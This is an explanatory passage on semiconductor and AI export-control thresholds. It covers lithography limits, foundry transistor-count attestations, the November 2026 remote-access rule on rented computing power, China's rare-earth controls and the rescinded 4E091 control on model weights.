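| ASML NXT:2000i, immersion | 1.35 | 50.0 | 35.7 | 1.4 | Covered |
| ASML EUV, 13.5 nm light | 0.33 | Not needed | Not needed | Not relevant | Covered by wavelength |

The formula gives the same answer for all immersion scanners with this lens aperture, so the entry also uses overlay to separate them. Overlay is the accuracy with which a machine aligns a new pattern with one already printed on the wafer. A limit of 1.50 nanometres covers the NXT:2000i and later models but excludes the NXT:1980Di, which exceeds it by a tenth of a nanometre. The Dutch government chose this limit for its own rule in 2023.

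BIS went further and added a band from 1.50 to 2.40 nanometres. ASML builds its scanners in the Netherlands, and a foreign machine with only a small share of American content normally falls outside the American rules. For this band, BIS reduced the permitted share of American content to zero if the machine was going to an advanced-node factory and the exporting country did not have it on its own control list. Whether the entry applied to these older scanners therefore depended on their end use, which was again defined by node. In September 2024 the Netherlands introduced its own licence requirement for these models.

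### Chinese 7 nm-class chips

In 2022 TechInsights found that SMIC, China's largest foundry, had made a 7 nm-class chip for mining bitcoin. A year later TechInsights found a more complex one, the Kirin 9000S, in a Huawei phone. SMIC had immersion scanners but no EUV machines. Immersion scanners print lines with a half-pitch of about 38 nm in one exposure, while the tightest wires in TSMC's 7 nm process have a half-pitch of 20 nm.

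Factories close this gap with multiple patterning. In one version, the factory prints widely spaced lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines. Each line leaves two walls of film, so the half-pitch falls from 38 to 19 nanometres. Repeating these steps brings it to 9.5 nanometres, which is fine enough for the fins in TSMC's process, which have a half-pitch of 15 nanometres. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips this way in 2018, without EUV.

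The American definition classifies the SMIC chips correctly. SMIC calls its processes "N+1" and "N+2", without a number of nanometres, so the result of a test based only on labels would have been open to dispute. The non-planar test is based on the structure of the transistors, and TechInsights could see the fins that make them non-planar.

The equipment limits worked less well. The resolution formula measures a single exposure, so its result of 35.7 nanometres is a poor guide to the smallest feature a factory can make with several exposures on the same scanner. The overlay limit is better suited to multiple patterning, because each extra pattern has to line up with the earlier ones. But it applies to the machine's rating when it is sold, and a factory can accept poorer alignment and throw away more chips. The new limits also did not cover scanners that Chinese factories already owned. In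 December 2025 TechInsights reported that SMIC had moved to a denser process, N+3, although it was still less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

Multiple patterning takes more steps and creates more chances for defects, so the controls may have limited how many chips SMIC can make more than how advanced those chips are. The node definition cannot measure that effect, because a factory meets it whether it makes a hundred working chips a month or a million. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that he expected Huawei to make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. Outsiders cannot confirm such estimates without knowing SMIC's yield.

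### Presuming that a chip is an AI chip

Chinese companies can also design a chip and have a foreign foundry make it. In October 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside, although American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC had made dies of this design for Sophgo, a Chinese company that denied any dealings with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research group in Washington, later estimated that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies.

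In January 2025 BIS introduced the foundry presumption, saying that companies had asked for clearer procedures for checking their customers. Under this rule a foundry or packaging company must assume that any logic chip with non-planar transistors, or from the 16/14 nm generation or later, is a data-centre chip under 3A090.a. Compliance was required from 31 January 2025, according to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025). ArentFox Schiff note that the presumption does not extend to the entries for computers that contain these chips.

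Most chips from these processes go into phones, cars and network equipment, so the foundry needed ways to overcome the presumption. ArentFox Schiff list three:

- The designer is on a list of approved designers, or qualifies as an authorized one.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and attests to its characteristics.
- A packaging company on a BIS list does the packaging and makes a similar attestation.

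Both kinds of attestation depend mainly on the number of transistors in the finished package, which must be below 30 billion. BIS has companies calculate this number by multiplying the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre by the area of each die, then adding the results for all the dies in the package. The foundry knows the density and the die area regardless of what the customer says about the chip.

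TSMC's 7 nm process fits about 91 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a die reaches the limit of 30 billion at about 330 square millimetres. At 16 nm, with about 29 million per square millimetre, the die would need to be more than 1,000 square millimetres. A scanner cannot print a die that large in one exposure, so no ordinary single-die chip from that generation reaches the limit.

The transistor count agrees fairly well with the thresholds for speed and performance density. Nvidia gives 80 billion transistors for the H100, 54 billion for the A100 and about 36 billion for the small L4, and 3A090.a covers all three. The V100 has 21 billion and is outside the entry. The H20 is an exception because it has the same die as the H100, with 80 billion transistors, but its combination of TPP and performance density keeps it outside the entry. A foundry looking only at the silicon would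 have to treat the H20 as an AI chip under 3A090.a. Nvidia avoids this result because it is an approved designer.

The January 2025 rule also raises the limit for packages without high-bandwidth memory to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, because ordinary chips are gaining transistors too.

### The November 2026 changes

Small design companies without approved status relied most on the transistor count, according to the Korean trade press report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026). The packaging list had 24 companies, six of them Korean, including Samsung Electronics. The article describes the scheme BIS wanted to stop, in which Chinese investors set up a front company in Southeast Asia, divide a design so that each chip stays below the limit, and order the chips from a foundry in Korea or Taiwan. The Sophgo case does not show that anyone did this,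 because TSMC made those dies before the limit existed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule that also deals with data centres, closed both attestation routes to designers that are located in certain countries or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one. These countries are those in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China and Russia, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A German design company can therefore still use the transistor count if its parent is German, but not if its parent is Chinese. National Law Review advises foundries to rescreen their customers by location and parent company.

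Suppose a Malaysian company designs a networking chip with 5 billion transistors for a 7 nm process. Before November, its foundry could attest that the chip had far fewer than 30 billion transistors and ship it without a licence. Now the foundry must presume that it is an AI chip unless BIS has approved the designer. The Malaysian company cannot qualify as an authorized designer because, according to Holland & Knight, only companies headquartered in Taiwan or in Country Groups A:1 and A:5, which consist mostly of American allies, are eligible.

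The rule also added a licence requirement for foundries and packagers that ship 3A090.a chips to any destination on behalf of a designer that is neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers without approval, since Israel is outside the eligible groups. BIS had replaced a test based on the chip with one based on its designer. This makes it harder to evade the control by splitting a design, but it also covers small chips that nobody would put in an AI cluster. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies may send BIS comments until 19 January 2027.

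### China's thresholds for rare earths

China has used the same kind of definition in its own export controls on rare earths, a group of metals needed for strong magnets, lasers and some chipmaking equipment. China dominates the processing of these metals. In October 2025 its Ministry of Commerce published Announcement 61, which provided for case-by-case review of rare-earth exports for certain uses. These included research on AI with potential military uses, as well as making logic chips at 14 nm or below, memory chips with 256 layers or more, and the equipment and materials for either type of chip.

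The Chinese limit for layers is double the American one. SK Hynix's 238-layer flash memory would fall below it, and Micron's 276-layer memory would fall above it. For logic chips, the Chinese text has "14" where the American text has "16/14". Read literally, the Chinese text covers Samsung's 14 nm process but not TSMC's 16 nm process, which belongs to the same generation. A magnet supplier would also need to find out which chips its customer's machines would make.

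O Povo's *China suspende controles de exportação sobre terras raras e minerais críticos* (2025) reports that the announcement would also have required foreign companies to ask Beijing for permission to re-export products made with Chinese materials.

These rules have been on hold since 7 November 2025, when the ministry suspended Announcement 61 and five related ones after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025). The suspension was to last until 10 November 2026, but on 9 November 2026 the ministry extended it to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the trade truce between the United States and China ends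 on the same date and that they were negotiating to extend it. China has not repealed the 14 nm and 256-layer thresholds, so they could apply again once the suspension ends.

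## Counting clusters and cloud access instead of single chips

The American limits on speed and density apply to each chip separately, so a buyer can avoid them by using more chips. Five thousand H20s, each below every threshold in 3A090, have about the same combined TPP as 750 H100s. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that BIS underestimated this workaround in 2022. Training a model on many weaker chips works, though it wastes power and effort.

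A company can also use listed chips without importing any. A cloud provider in Malaysia can give a customer in Beijing a login, and the customer uploads its data, trains a model on the provider's chips and downloads the weights. The Chinese speech-recognition company iFlytek rented time on Nvidia A100s through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes renting as the easiest option for companies that cannot buy the chips. McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reported that the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed was under suspicion in November 2026 of selling such access to Chinese companies.

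A limit on total computing power could deal with both problems, but its drafters have to decide which chips to add together. Since 2022 the US government has tried adding up the chips in a given space, in a building, in a country and held by certain customers.

### Supercomputers as speed within a volume

In October 2022 BIS restricted supercomputers in China as well as chips, as K&L Gates' *U.S. Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022) explains. The regulations define a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision or 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is 10^15 floating-point operations per second. That volume would hold 400 equipment racks, each four feet square and six and a half feet high.

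The definition is part of an end-use control. An exporter needs a licence for many chips and computers, including some it could otherwise ship freely to China, if it knows they are for a supercomputer there. Under this control, the government could object to the H20 in April 2025 even though the chip was unlisted. Nvidia rates the H20 at 44 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so about 4,500 of them make a supercomputer.

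Without the limit on physical volume, the office computers of a large city might together count as a supercomputer. The limit has little effect on modern AI clusters because they are compact. About 1,500 H100s reach 100 petaflops at 64 bits and fit into fewer than 50 racks.

Bit length causes more trouble, as it did for Adjusted Peak Performance. Nvidia cut the H800's 64-bit speed to about 1 trillion operations per second, so the 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3 had a peak of only 2 petaflops at 64 bits. They had 137 petaflops in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which is also below the limit, and about 2,000 petaflops at 16 bits, which matters more for AI. DeepSeek's cluster therefore seems to have fallen outside the definition, unless BIS counts TF32 as 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's chips store TF32 numbers in 32 bits but multiply them using fewer bits.

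### The reporting threshold of 2023

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI counted clusters instead of single chips. Companies had to tell the government the existence, location and total computing power of any cluster they owned that could perform 10^20 operations per second for training AI. The requirement covered only clusters whose machines were in one data centre and connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. Companies did not need permission to build or run these clusters.

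The order did not specify a bit length. A cluster would have needed about 101,000 H100s to reach the cluster threshold at 16 bits, but only about 51,000 at 8 bits. Running at full speed, a cluster at that threshold could perform 10^26 operations, the order's threshold for reporting a training run, in less than twelve days.

An owner could have avoided the cluster threshold by dividing the machines between two buildings. Using a slower network would also have put a cluster outside the definition, though it would have made training somewhat less efficient. In September 2024 BIS proposed requiring quarterly reports and raising the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule.

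The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained powerful models. The department published a proposal in January 2024.

### Rationing computing power by country

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published a week before Biden left office, would have limited how much computing power most countries could import. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries, in which eighteen allies could import unlimited amounts. China and other countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau, faced a presumption of denial. Every other country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 49,900 H100s, which could grow by up to 100 per cent if its government made security commitments to the United States.

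Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares this to Allied rationing in the First World War. The middle group included India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates. India would have had the same default allocation as Poland, although its population is nearly forty times as large.

Small orders did not count towards the allocation. Under a licence exception, each recipient could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Large operators could apply for approval as validated end users. Those from the United States and certain allies could then build data centres in most of the world if they kept at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and those allies, and no more than 7 per cent in any other single country.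 A company from the middle group could get approval for specified sites. Hughes Hubbard & Reed calculate that this could have given one company more than six times the default allocation of its whole country. Companies without approval would have competed for what was left of the allocation.

An exporter can work out a chip's TPP from a data sheet, but it cannot know how much its competitors have already shipped to Poland, so BIS would have had to keep a running total for each country. The allocation also did not distinguish between one large cluster and many separate ones, although a single large cluster can finish a training run much sooner. It limited where the chips were located, regardless of who rented them.

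None of this took effect in practice, because BIS announced just before the compliance date of 15 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to National Law Review, BIS guidance that month instead advised exporters to scrutinise data centres above 10 megawatts. That is enough power for several thousand H100s.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The rule that replaced the allocations counts computing power by customer. BIS (2026) described its purpose as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip shipments. The new end-use control, in section 744.24 of the regulations, applies to chips in 3A090 other than high-bandwidth memory, computers in 4A090, the related .z items, and associated software and technology. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million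 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in the listed countries.

Those countries are Macau and the 22 members of Country Group D:5, among them China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is covered. BIS's explanation of the rule, which Holland & Knight quote, extends it to a customer from another country that trains models for a covered company or provides models to one. For example, the supplier of 1,000 H100s in Thailand would need a licence if it knew that a Japanese software house was renting them to train a model for a Chinese carmaker.

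Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by asking no questions. It must find out how the data centre screens its customers and be able to give that information to BIS. According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), the screening must look for any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries, which is broader than the headquarters test. A Singapore start-up with a Chinese minority shareholder would not be a covered company for that reason alone, but the data centre would still have to find out about the investment. BIS wanted to keep companies from escaping the rule through spin-offs and restructuring.

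No licence exception applies. Morrison Foerster explain that the usual exemption for foreign products with little American content is also unavailable, so the controls cover a Taiwanese server containing H100s. WilmerHale add that data centres run by American companies abroad are not exempt. BIS can also notify individual companies by letter that they need a licence, as it did with Nvidia and the H20. It reviews applications case by case.

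The main exemption is for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. A shop's ranking software qualifies, but not if it also writes product descriptions, because the definition excludes systems that generate new content.

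The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who will use the chips, except that American-owned buyers are excluded. National Law Review reports that the four Asian countries became top-ten importers of AI chips as sales to China fell. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS will consider how well a country's own export controls work when it reviews applications, and that the Commerce Department can extend the requirement to more countries. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the American rules. Holland & Knight reports that the United Arab Emirates is subject to its own requirement, with an exception for companies that the US government has approved in advance.

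Chips already on their way when the rule took effect on 19 November 2026 could still arrive under the old rules within 30 days. A data centre that was already providing "significant" computing power to covered companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue, or it may "face future export restrictions". Applying by that date is not enough. WilmerHale point out that BIS did not identify the prohibition that such a licence would lift or define "significant" for this purpose, though it seems to mean the 12-million threshold.

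### How much computing power 12 million TPP is

National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s or H200s, or 95 servers with eight of these chips each, exceed the limit. With Nvidia's newer chips, it takes 334 B200s or 223 B300s. Five racks of the GB200 system, with 72 B200 chips each, also exceed it.

For 16-bit arithmetic, 12 million TPP equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so at full speed the chips would perform 2.4 × 10^25 operations. Real training runs fall short of peak speed, and at 40 per cent of peak the total is about 9.5 × 10^24 operations.

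That is nearly three times what DeepSeek needed for the main training run of V3. A Chinese company could stay under the limit and train a model of that size in a little over four months. It would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold of the removed control on model weights. Training at 8 bits with the same efficiency would double the number of operations the data centre could do in a given time, while using B300s would reduce it. The B300's TPP reflects its 4-bit speed, so the limit allows only 222 of them, which together have two thirds of the 16-bit speed of 757 H100s.

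The next table compares the limit with the earlier ones. The numbers of H100s are approximate.

| Threshold | Chips added together | H100s | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer, October 2022 | 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet | 1,500 | Licence for many items sent to such a machine in China |
| Executive order, October 2023 | 10^20 operations per second in one data centre | 51,000 to 101,000 | Report to the government; revoked in January 2025 |
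| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | 790 million TPP in one country | 49,900 | Default cap on imports; never enforced |
| Exception in the AI Diffusion Rule | 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year | 1,700 | No licence needed; never enforced |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | 12 million TPP for covered customers of a data centre or linked data centres | 758 | Licence |

The remote-access limit is the lowest in the table. A Chinese company can now rent up to 758 chips abroad before the supplier needs a licence, whereas under the H200 policy it could get BIS approval to buy 75,000, almost a hundred times as many. The purchases also needed a licence, so the two policies are consistent, but the rental limit has little effect on a company that can import so many chips.

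TPP measures speed, so the rule limits how many chips customers can use at once, however long they use them. A company that rents 3,000 H100s for one month gets about 3 × 10^24 operations at 40 per cent of peak speed. This is a third of what 757 chips provide in a year, but only the one-month rental exceeds the limit. The rule also treats running a finished model the same as training one.

According to WilmerHale, aggregate TPP covers advanced chips and listed equipment. If so, chips outside 3A090 would not count towards the threshold, and a data centre in Malaysia could offer Chinese customers 10,000 H20s without approaching it. Together these chips have almost twice the TPP that the rule allows, and each is faster than an H100 at writing answers for a single user. Customers could therefore still get around the limit by combining many chips that the list leaves out.

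### Split orders, distant sites and growing customers

Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of four unrelated cloud providers in four countries. Each provider supplies 11.1 million TPP, which is below the limit, but the company has 44.3 million in total. The rule adds up capacity by data centre, not by customer, so no provider needs a licence if none of the four has other covered customers. Even a conscientious provider might not learn about the other three. The price would not prevent this, because 700 chips cost about $12 million a year at $2 per chip-hour, the rent that DeepSeek assumed for its H800s.

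Other covered customers could change the result. WilmerHale understand BIS to add together the access that all covered companies receive at a data centre. On this reading, three unrelated Chinese companies with 300 H100s each would bring a data centre over the limit. National Law Review's other summary of the rule refers instead to access for "a company", and a provider that counted each customer separately would find all three well below the limit. Morrison Foerster advise companies to raise the aggregation method with BIS in their comments on the rule.

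Four separate clusters are also less useful than one for training a model, because the links between them are slow. If data centres work together, the rule treats them as linked and adds up their capacity. The definition, as Steptoe quotes it, covers centres whose network lets them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". The links can be physical or digital, and the centres can be any distance apart. If one cloud provider has 500 H100s in Thailand and 500 in Brazil, and a Chinese customer trains one model on both, the total is 15.8 million TPP and the supplier needs a licence. Neither the supercomputer definition nor the 2023 order would have covered this arrangement, because they added up only machines in one place.

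New training methods make the boundary less clear. In ordinary training, chips exchange results at every step. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that they had trained language models on eight separate groups of chips that communicated 500 times less often, with equally good results. Suppose a model has 10 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 20 gigabytes in total. Sending them over an ordinary connection of 1 gigabit per second takes 160 seconds. If each training step takes 10 seconds, an exchange after every step would make training take 17 times as long. An exchange after every 500 steps would add only about 3 per cent to the training time.

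A customer could therefore use its own software to coordinate a training run across the four providers. It is hard to tell whether data centres that exchange a file every hour and a half operate "as a unified whole", especially if their owners have no dealings with each other. The 2023 order used a clearer test, network speed, but a developer using these methods could easily stay below its threshold of 100 gigabits per second. BIS's wording covers more arrangements but is more open to dispute.

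A chip supplier can know only what is likely when it ships, so growth after delivery is a separate problem. For example, an Indian data centre might buy 5,000 H100s and rent 300 of them (4.7 million TPP) to a Chinese games company. The sale would need no licence under the new end-use control. If the games company wanted 900 chips (14.2 million TPP) two years later, the supplier would have done nothing wrong, but the data centre would need its own licence, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country. This duty applies to whoever has the chips, even if they had no part in importing them. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers must warn recipients about this duty when they ship without a licence.

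The same data centre could go over the limit without renting out any more chips. If a Chinese group bought an Indian customer that used 600 H100s, those chips would start to count because the customer's ultimate parent had changed. The data centre would have to keep checking who owned its customers.

On paper the rule handles growth well, but enforcement depends on the data centre's honesty. BIS inspectors can count the chips in a building, but they can't tell by looking who is using them, and the rental records belong to a foreign company. BIS's main leverage is that the company will want more chips. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Those figures would help find undeclared clusters but would not identify the customers.

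### Whether renting computing power is an export

BIS said in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took a similar view of software that foreigners use on an American server, as long as they cannot download it and receive no code or controlled technology.

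Many members of Congress concluded that BIS needed a new law to regulate cloud services. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control foreigners' access to listed items through the internet or cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced a Senate version, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill had not become law when BIS issued its rule, and it will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

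WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the rule without such a law. BIS had campaigned for the bill, which suggests that it thought its existing powers were too narrow, or at least uncertain. According to the press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided.

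BIS has a reasonable answer for new shipments. A chip is a commodity, and the government has long required export licences when the seller knows the buyer will use an item in a prohibited way. The 2009 opinion concerned the company that provides computing power, while the new rule applies first to the company that ships the chips. The argument is weaker when a data centre lets an existing customer use more of the chips the data centre already owns, because nothing is shipped and no one takes possession of anything. BIS can point out that the regulations define a transfer within a country to include a change in end use, but under that reading it comes close to requiring a licence for the service itself.

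The bill would still matter if BIS is right, because the rule does not apply to data centres in the United States. The rule does not stop a Chinese company that cannot rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia from renting them in Virginia. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the bill as a way to bring some foreign use of US-based computers under export control.

Since 2023 the regulations have required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China or another listed country. Most companies took this to cover chips that such an entity bought or received. BIS now makes the more contentious claim that the requirement always covered more, including chips for a data centre where the entity was the exclusive or primary remote user, with over 50 per cent of the computing power. The 50 per cent figure appears in BIS's explanation of the 2026 rule.

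The two tests can give opposite results. If a Chinese company rents 240 of the 400 H100s in a small data centre, it has 3.8 million TPP, far below the new limit, but it is the primary user, so BIS would say that the chips needed a licence under the older rule. If the same company rents 2,000 of the 100,000 H100s in a large data centre, its share is only 2 per cent, but it has 31.7 million TPP, so the new rule applies. A company that splits its orders to stay below 12 million TPP therefore also has to choose data centres large enough that it is not the primary user. In the example of the four providers, each would need at least 1,400 H100s.

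BIS advises companies that broke the older rule, as BIS now interprets it, to disclose the violation voluntarily. Morrison Foerster call BIS's assertions about past deployments "significant but contestable", and National Law Review treats the interpretation as retroactive. A supplier that sold chips to a Malaysian data centre in 2024 could argue that BIS's published advice put computing services outside the regulations. BIS could answer that the advice was about services and the supplier had exported chips.

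Courts may not settle the matter soon. The 2018 export control law exempts BIS's decisions from most ordinary judicial review, so a judge might not consider the question until BIS tries to penalise a company for a past sale.

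## Listing model weights and software

BIS's rules on renting chips apply to the machines that produce model weights. From January 2025 to November 2026, the American list also had an entry, 4E091, for the weights themselves. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* describes the entry as the first export control on AI model weights.

### What entry 4E091 covered

The entry was part of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), it covered the "parameters" (any values a model learns in training) of unpublished models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Developers had to count all training toward that total, including later fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a finished model), but not the collection and curation of training data.

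BIS chose to control the weights because the other parts of a model are easier to get. Developers often publish their designs and code, or rivals can work them out, but reproducing the weights takes thousands of chips. Someone who has the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with weapons or cyberattacks.

Sending listed weights to any country required a licence. BIS would presume denial unless the recipient had its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 allies. Recipients from those countries could use a licence exception instead. They could also store the weights in any other country except Macau and the embargoed countries, if the facility met security standards. The entry also covered models trained abroad on listed chips under American jurisdiction. A company in Dubai that trained such a model on H100s would have needed American permission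 to send the weights to Cairo.

Operations used in fine-tuning are added to those used in the original training, so a fine-tuned copy of a listed model has at least as high a count as the original. The entry could therefore cover a copy with slightly different weights. According to a note in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, a foreign-trained model remained subject to the rule after fine-tuning or quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits.

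Synthetic data, which one model generates to train another, fits this definition badly. Generating it can take a lot of computing power, but a developer could argue that it counts as collecting data. A recital in the EU's AI Act, by contrast, expressly includes synthetic data generation in a model's training compute.

### Published models and a rising threshold

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted models whose weights had been published. At the time it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits of open models to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks. BIS also wanted the threshold to rise as open models improved, so Note 2 to the entry exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to train one as capable as the best published model. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to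 steal a closed model if a better one was free.

If a company publishes a model that would take 4 × 10^26 operations to match, closed models trained with fewer operations come off the list. Under Note 1, anyone can also train the published model further without the result being listed, as long as the extra training takes no more than 25 per cent of the Note 2 figure, or 10^26 operations in this case. The limit is never lower than 2 × 10^25 operations, a minimum that applies when the Note 2 figure is below 8 × 10^25.

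The number of operations it "would take" is hypothetical and depends on the training method. If researchers find a method that needs half as many operations, the threshold in the example falls to 2 × 10^26, even though the published model has not changed. A closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations under the old method then goes back on the list, despite being weaker than the published one.

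Note 2 defined capability as a model's combined score on "widely used benchmarks", which are standard tests for AI models. Exporters could classify their own models or ask BIS to do it, with technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. The note did not limit whose published models counted, so a Chinese company could have relaxed the American control by releasing a capable enough model.

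### Never enforced, then removed

The entry took effect with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025. In May, before exporters had to comply, Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The interim final rule of 19 November 2026 removed 4E091 and the provision on foreign-trained models, according to Holland & Knight.

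Without an entry of their own, closed weights generally fall into the residual class EAR99, though end-use controls still apply. In May 2025 BIS warned that training a model for a company headquartered in China could be a sign of a prohibited use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A foreign company that did such training could be added to the Entity List if the model could support those uses.

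### Who can count the operations

A developer can estimate training compute from the model, at about six operations per weight per token, or from the hardware:

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. The developer has the records for both methods and can compare the results.

An outsider usually has to guess at least one of the numbers. Suppose an inspector learns that a company ran 20,000 H100s for 100 days. At peak speed with 16-bit numbers, the chips would have performed 1.7 × 10^26 operations. At 40 per cent utilisation the total is 6.8 × 10^25, below the threshold of 10^26, and at 60 per cent it is just above. The inspector also has to know whether all the chips worked on one model. Even with the weights, the inspector could not tell how many tokens the developer used.

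Regulators can tolerate some error if the consequences are mild. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept estimates with an error margin of 30 per cent, so a developer who reports 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith might have used 1.04 × 10^25, slightly above the EU's threshold. An exporter would want a more precise figure to know whether sending a file is a crime.

### How capability separates from training compute

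In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. In that time the chips could have performed at most about 2.5 × 10^19 operations, one four-millionth of the threshold in 4E091. The fine-tuned model outperformed o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, on competition mathematics.

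The experiment still relied on models that had taken large amounts of compute to train. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.5 × 10^24 operations for the one used here, and Google had paid to train the Gemini model. The experiment also tested only mathematics. But a count of the student model's training operations includes Alibaba's training and leaves out the operations Google used to train Gemini.

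Keeping a model's weights secret does not prevent distillation, because the student model learns from the original model's answers. Customers can get these through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send questions to the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security left API access unrestricted so that foreigners could use the best American models without holding the weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation. Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with these companies and supports stricter chip controls, and outsiders cannot check its numbers.

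Extra computation at run time can also improve a model's performance without changing its weights. When Muennighoff and colleagues made their model keep reasoning after it tried to stop, its score on a 30-question mathematics exam rose from 50 to 57 per cent, a gain of only two questions. The effect was larger for OpenAI's o3 when the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview version on visual puzzles in December 2024. The model scored 75.7 per cent in a low-compute setting and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. A threshold on training compute does not distinguish between these two results, because they came from the same model.

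The threshold in 4E091 can also miss specialised models. BIS justified the control partly on the grounds that a model trained on biological sequences could help non-experts make weapons. Evo 2, an open DNA model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, took about 2 × 10^24 operations to train, one fiftieth of the threshold. Its developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data as a precaution. President Biden's 2023 executive order had set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but 4E091 applied its general threshold to all models.

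### The dispute over compute as a proxy

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* for using training compute as a first filter. More compute generally gives a more capable model, and more capable models can do more harm. Training compute is also cheap to measure, and developers can calculate it before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. Heim and Koessler propose that regulators use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine more closely, and then use other evidence, such as tests of what a model can do, to decide what precautions its developer must take.

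A high threshold also spares small developers. At 40 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, performing 10^26 operations on H100s costs about $140 million. A university laboratory or a start-up fine-tuning someone else's model can usually be sure it is far below the threshold.

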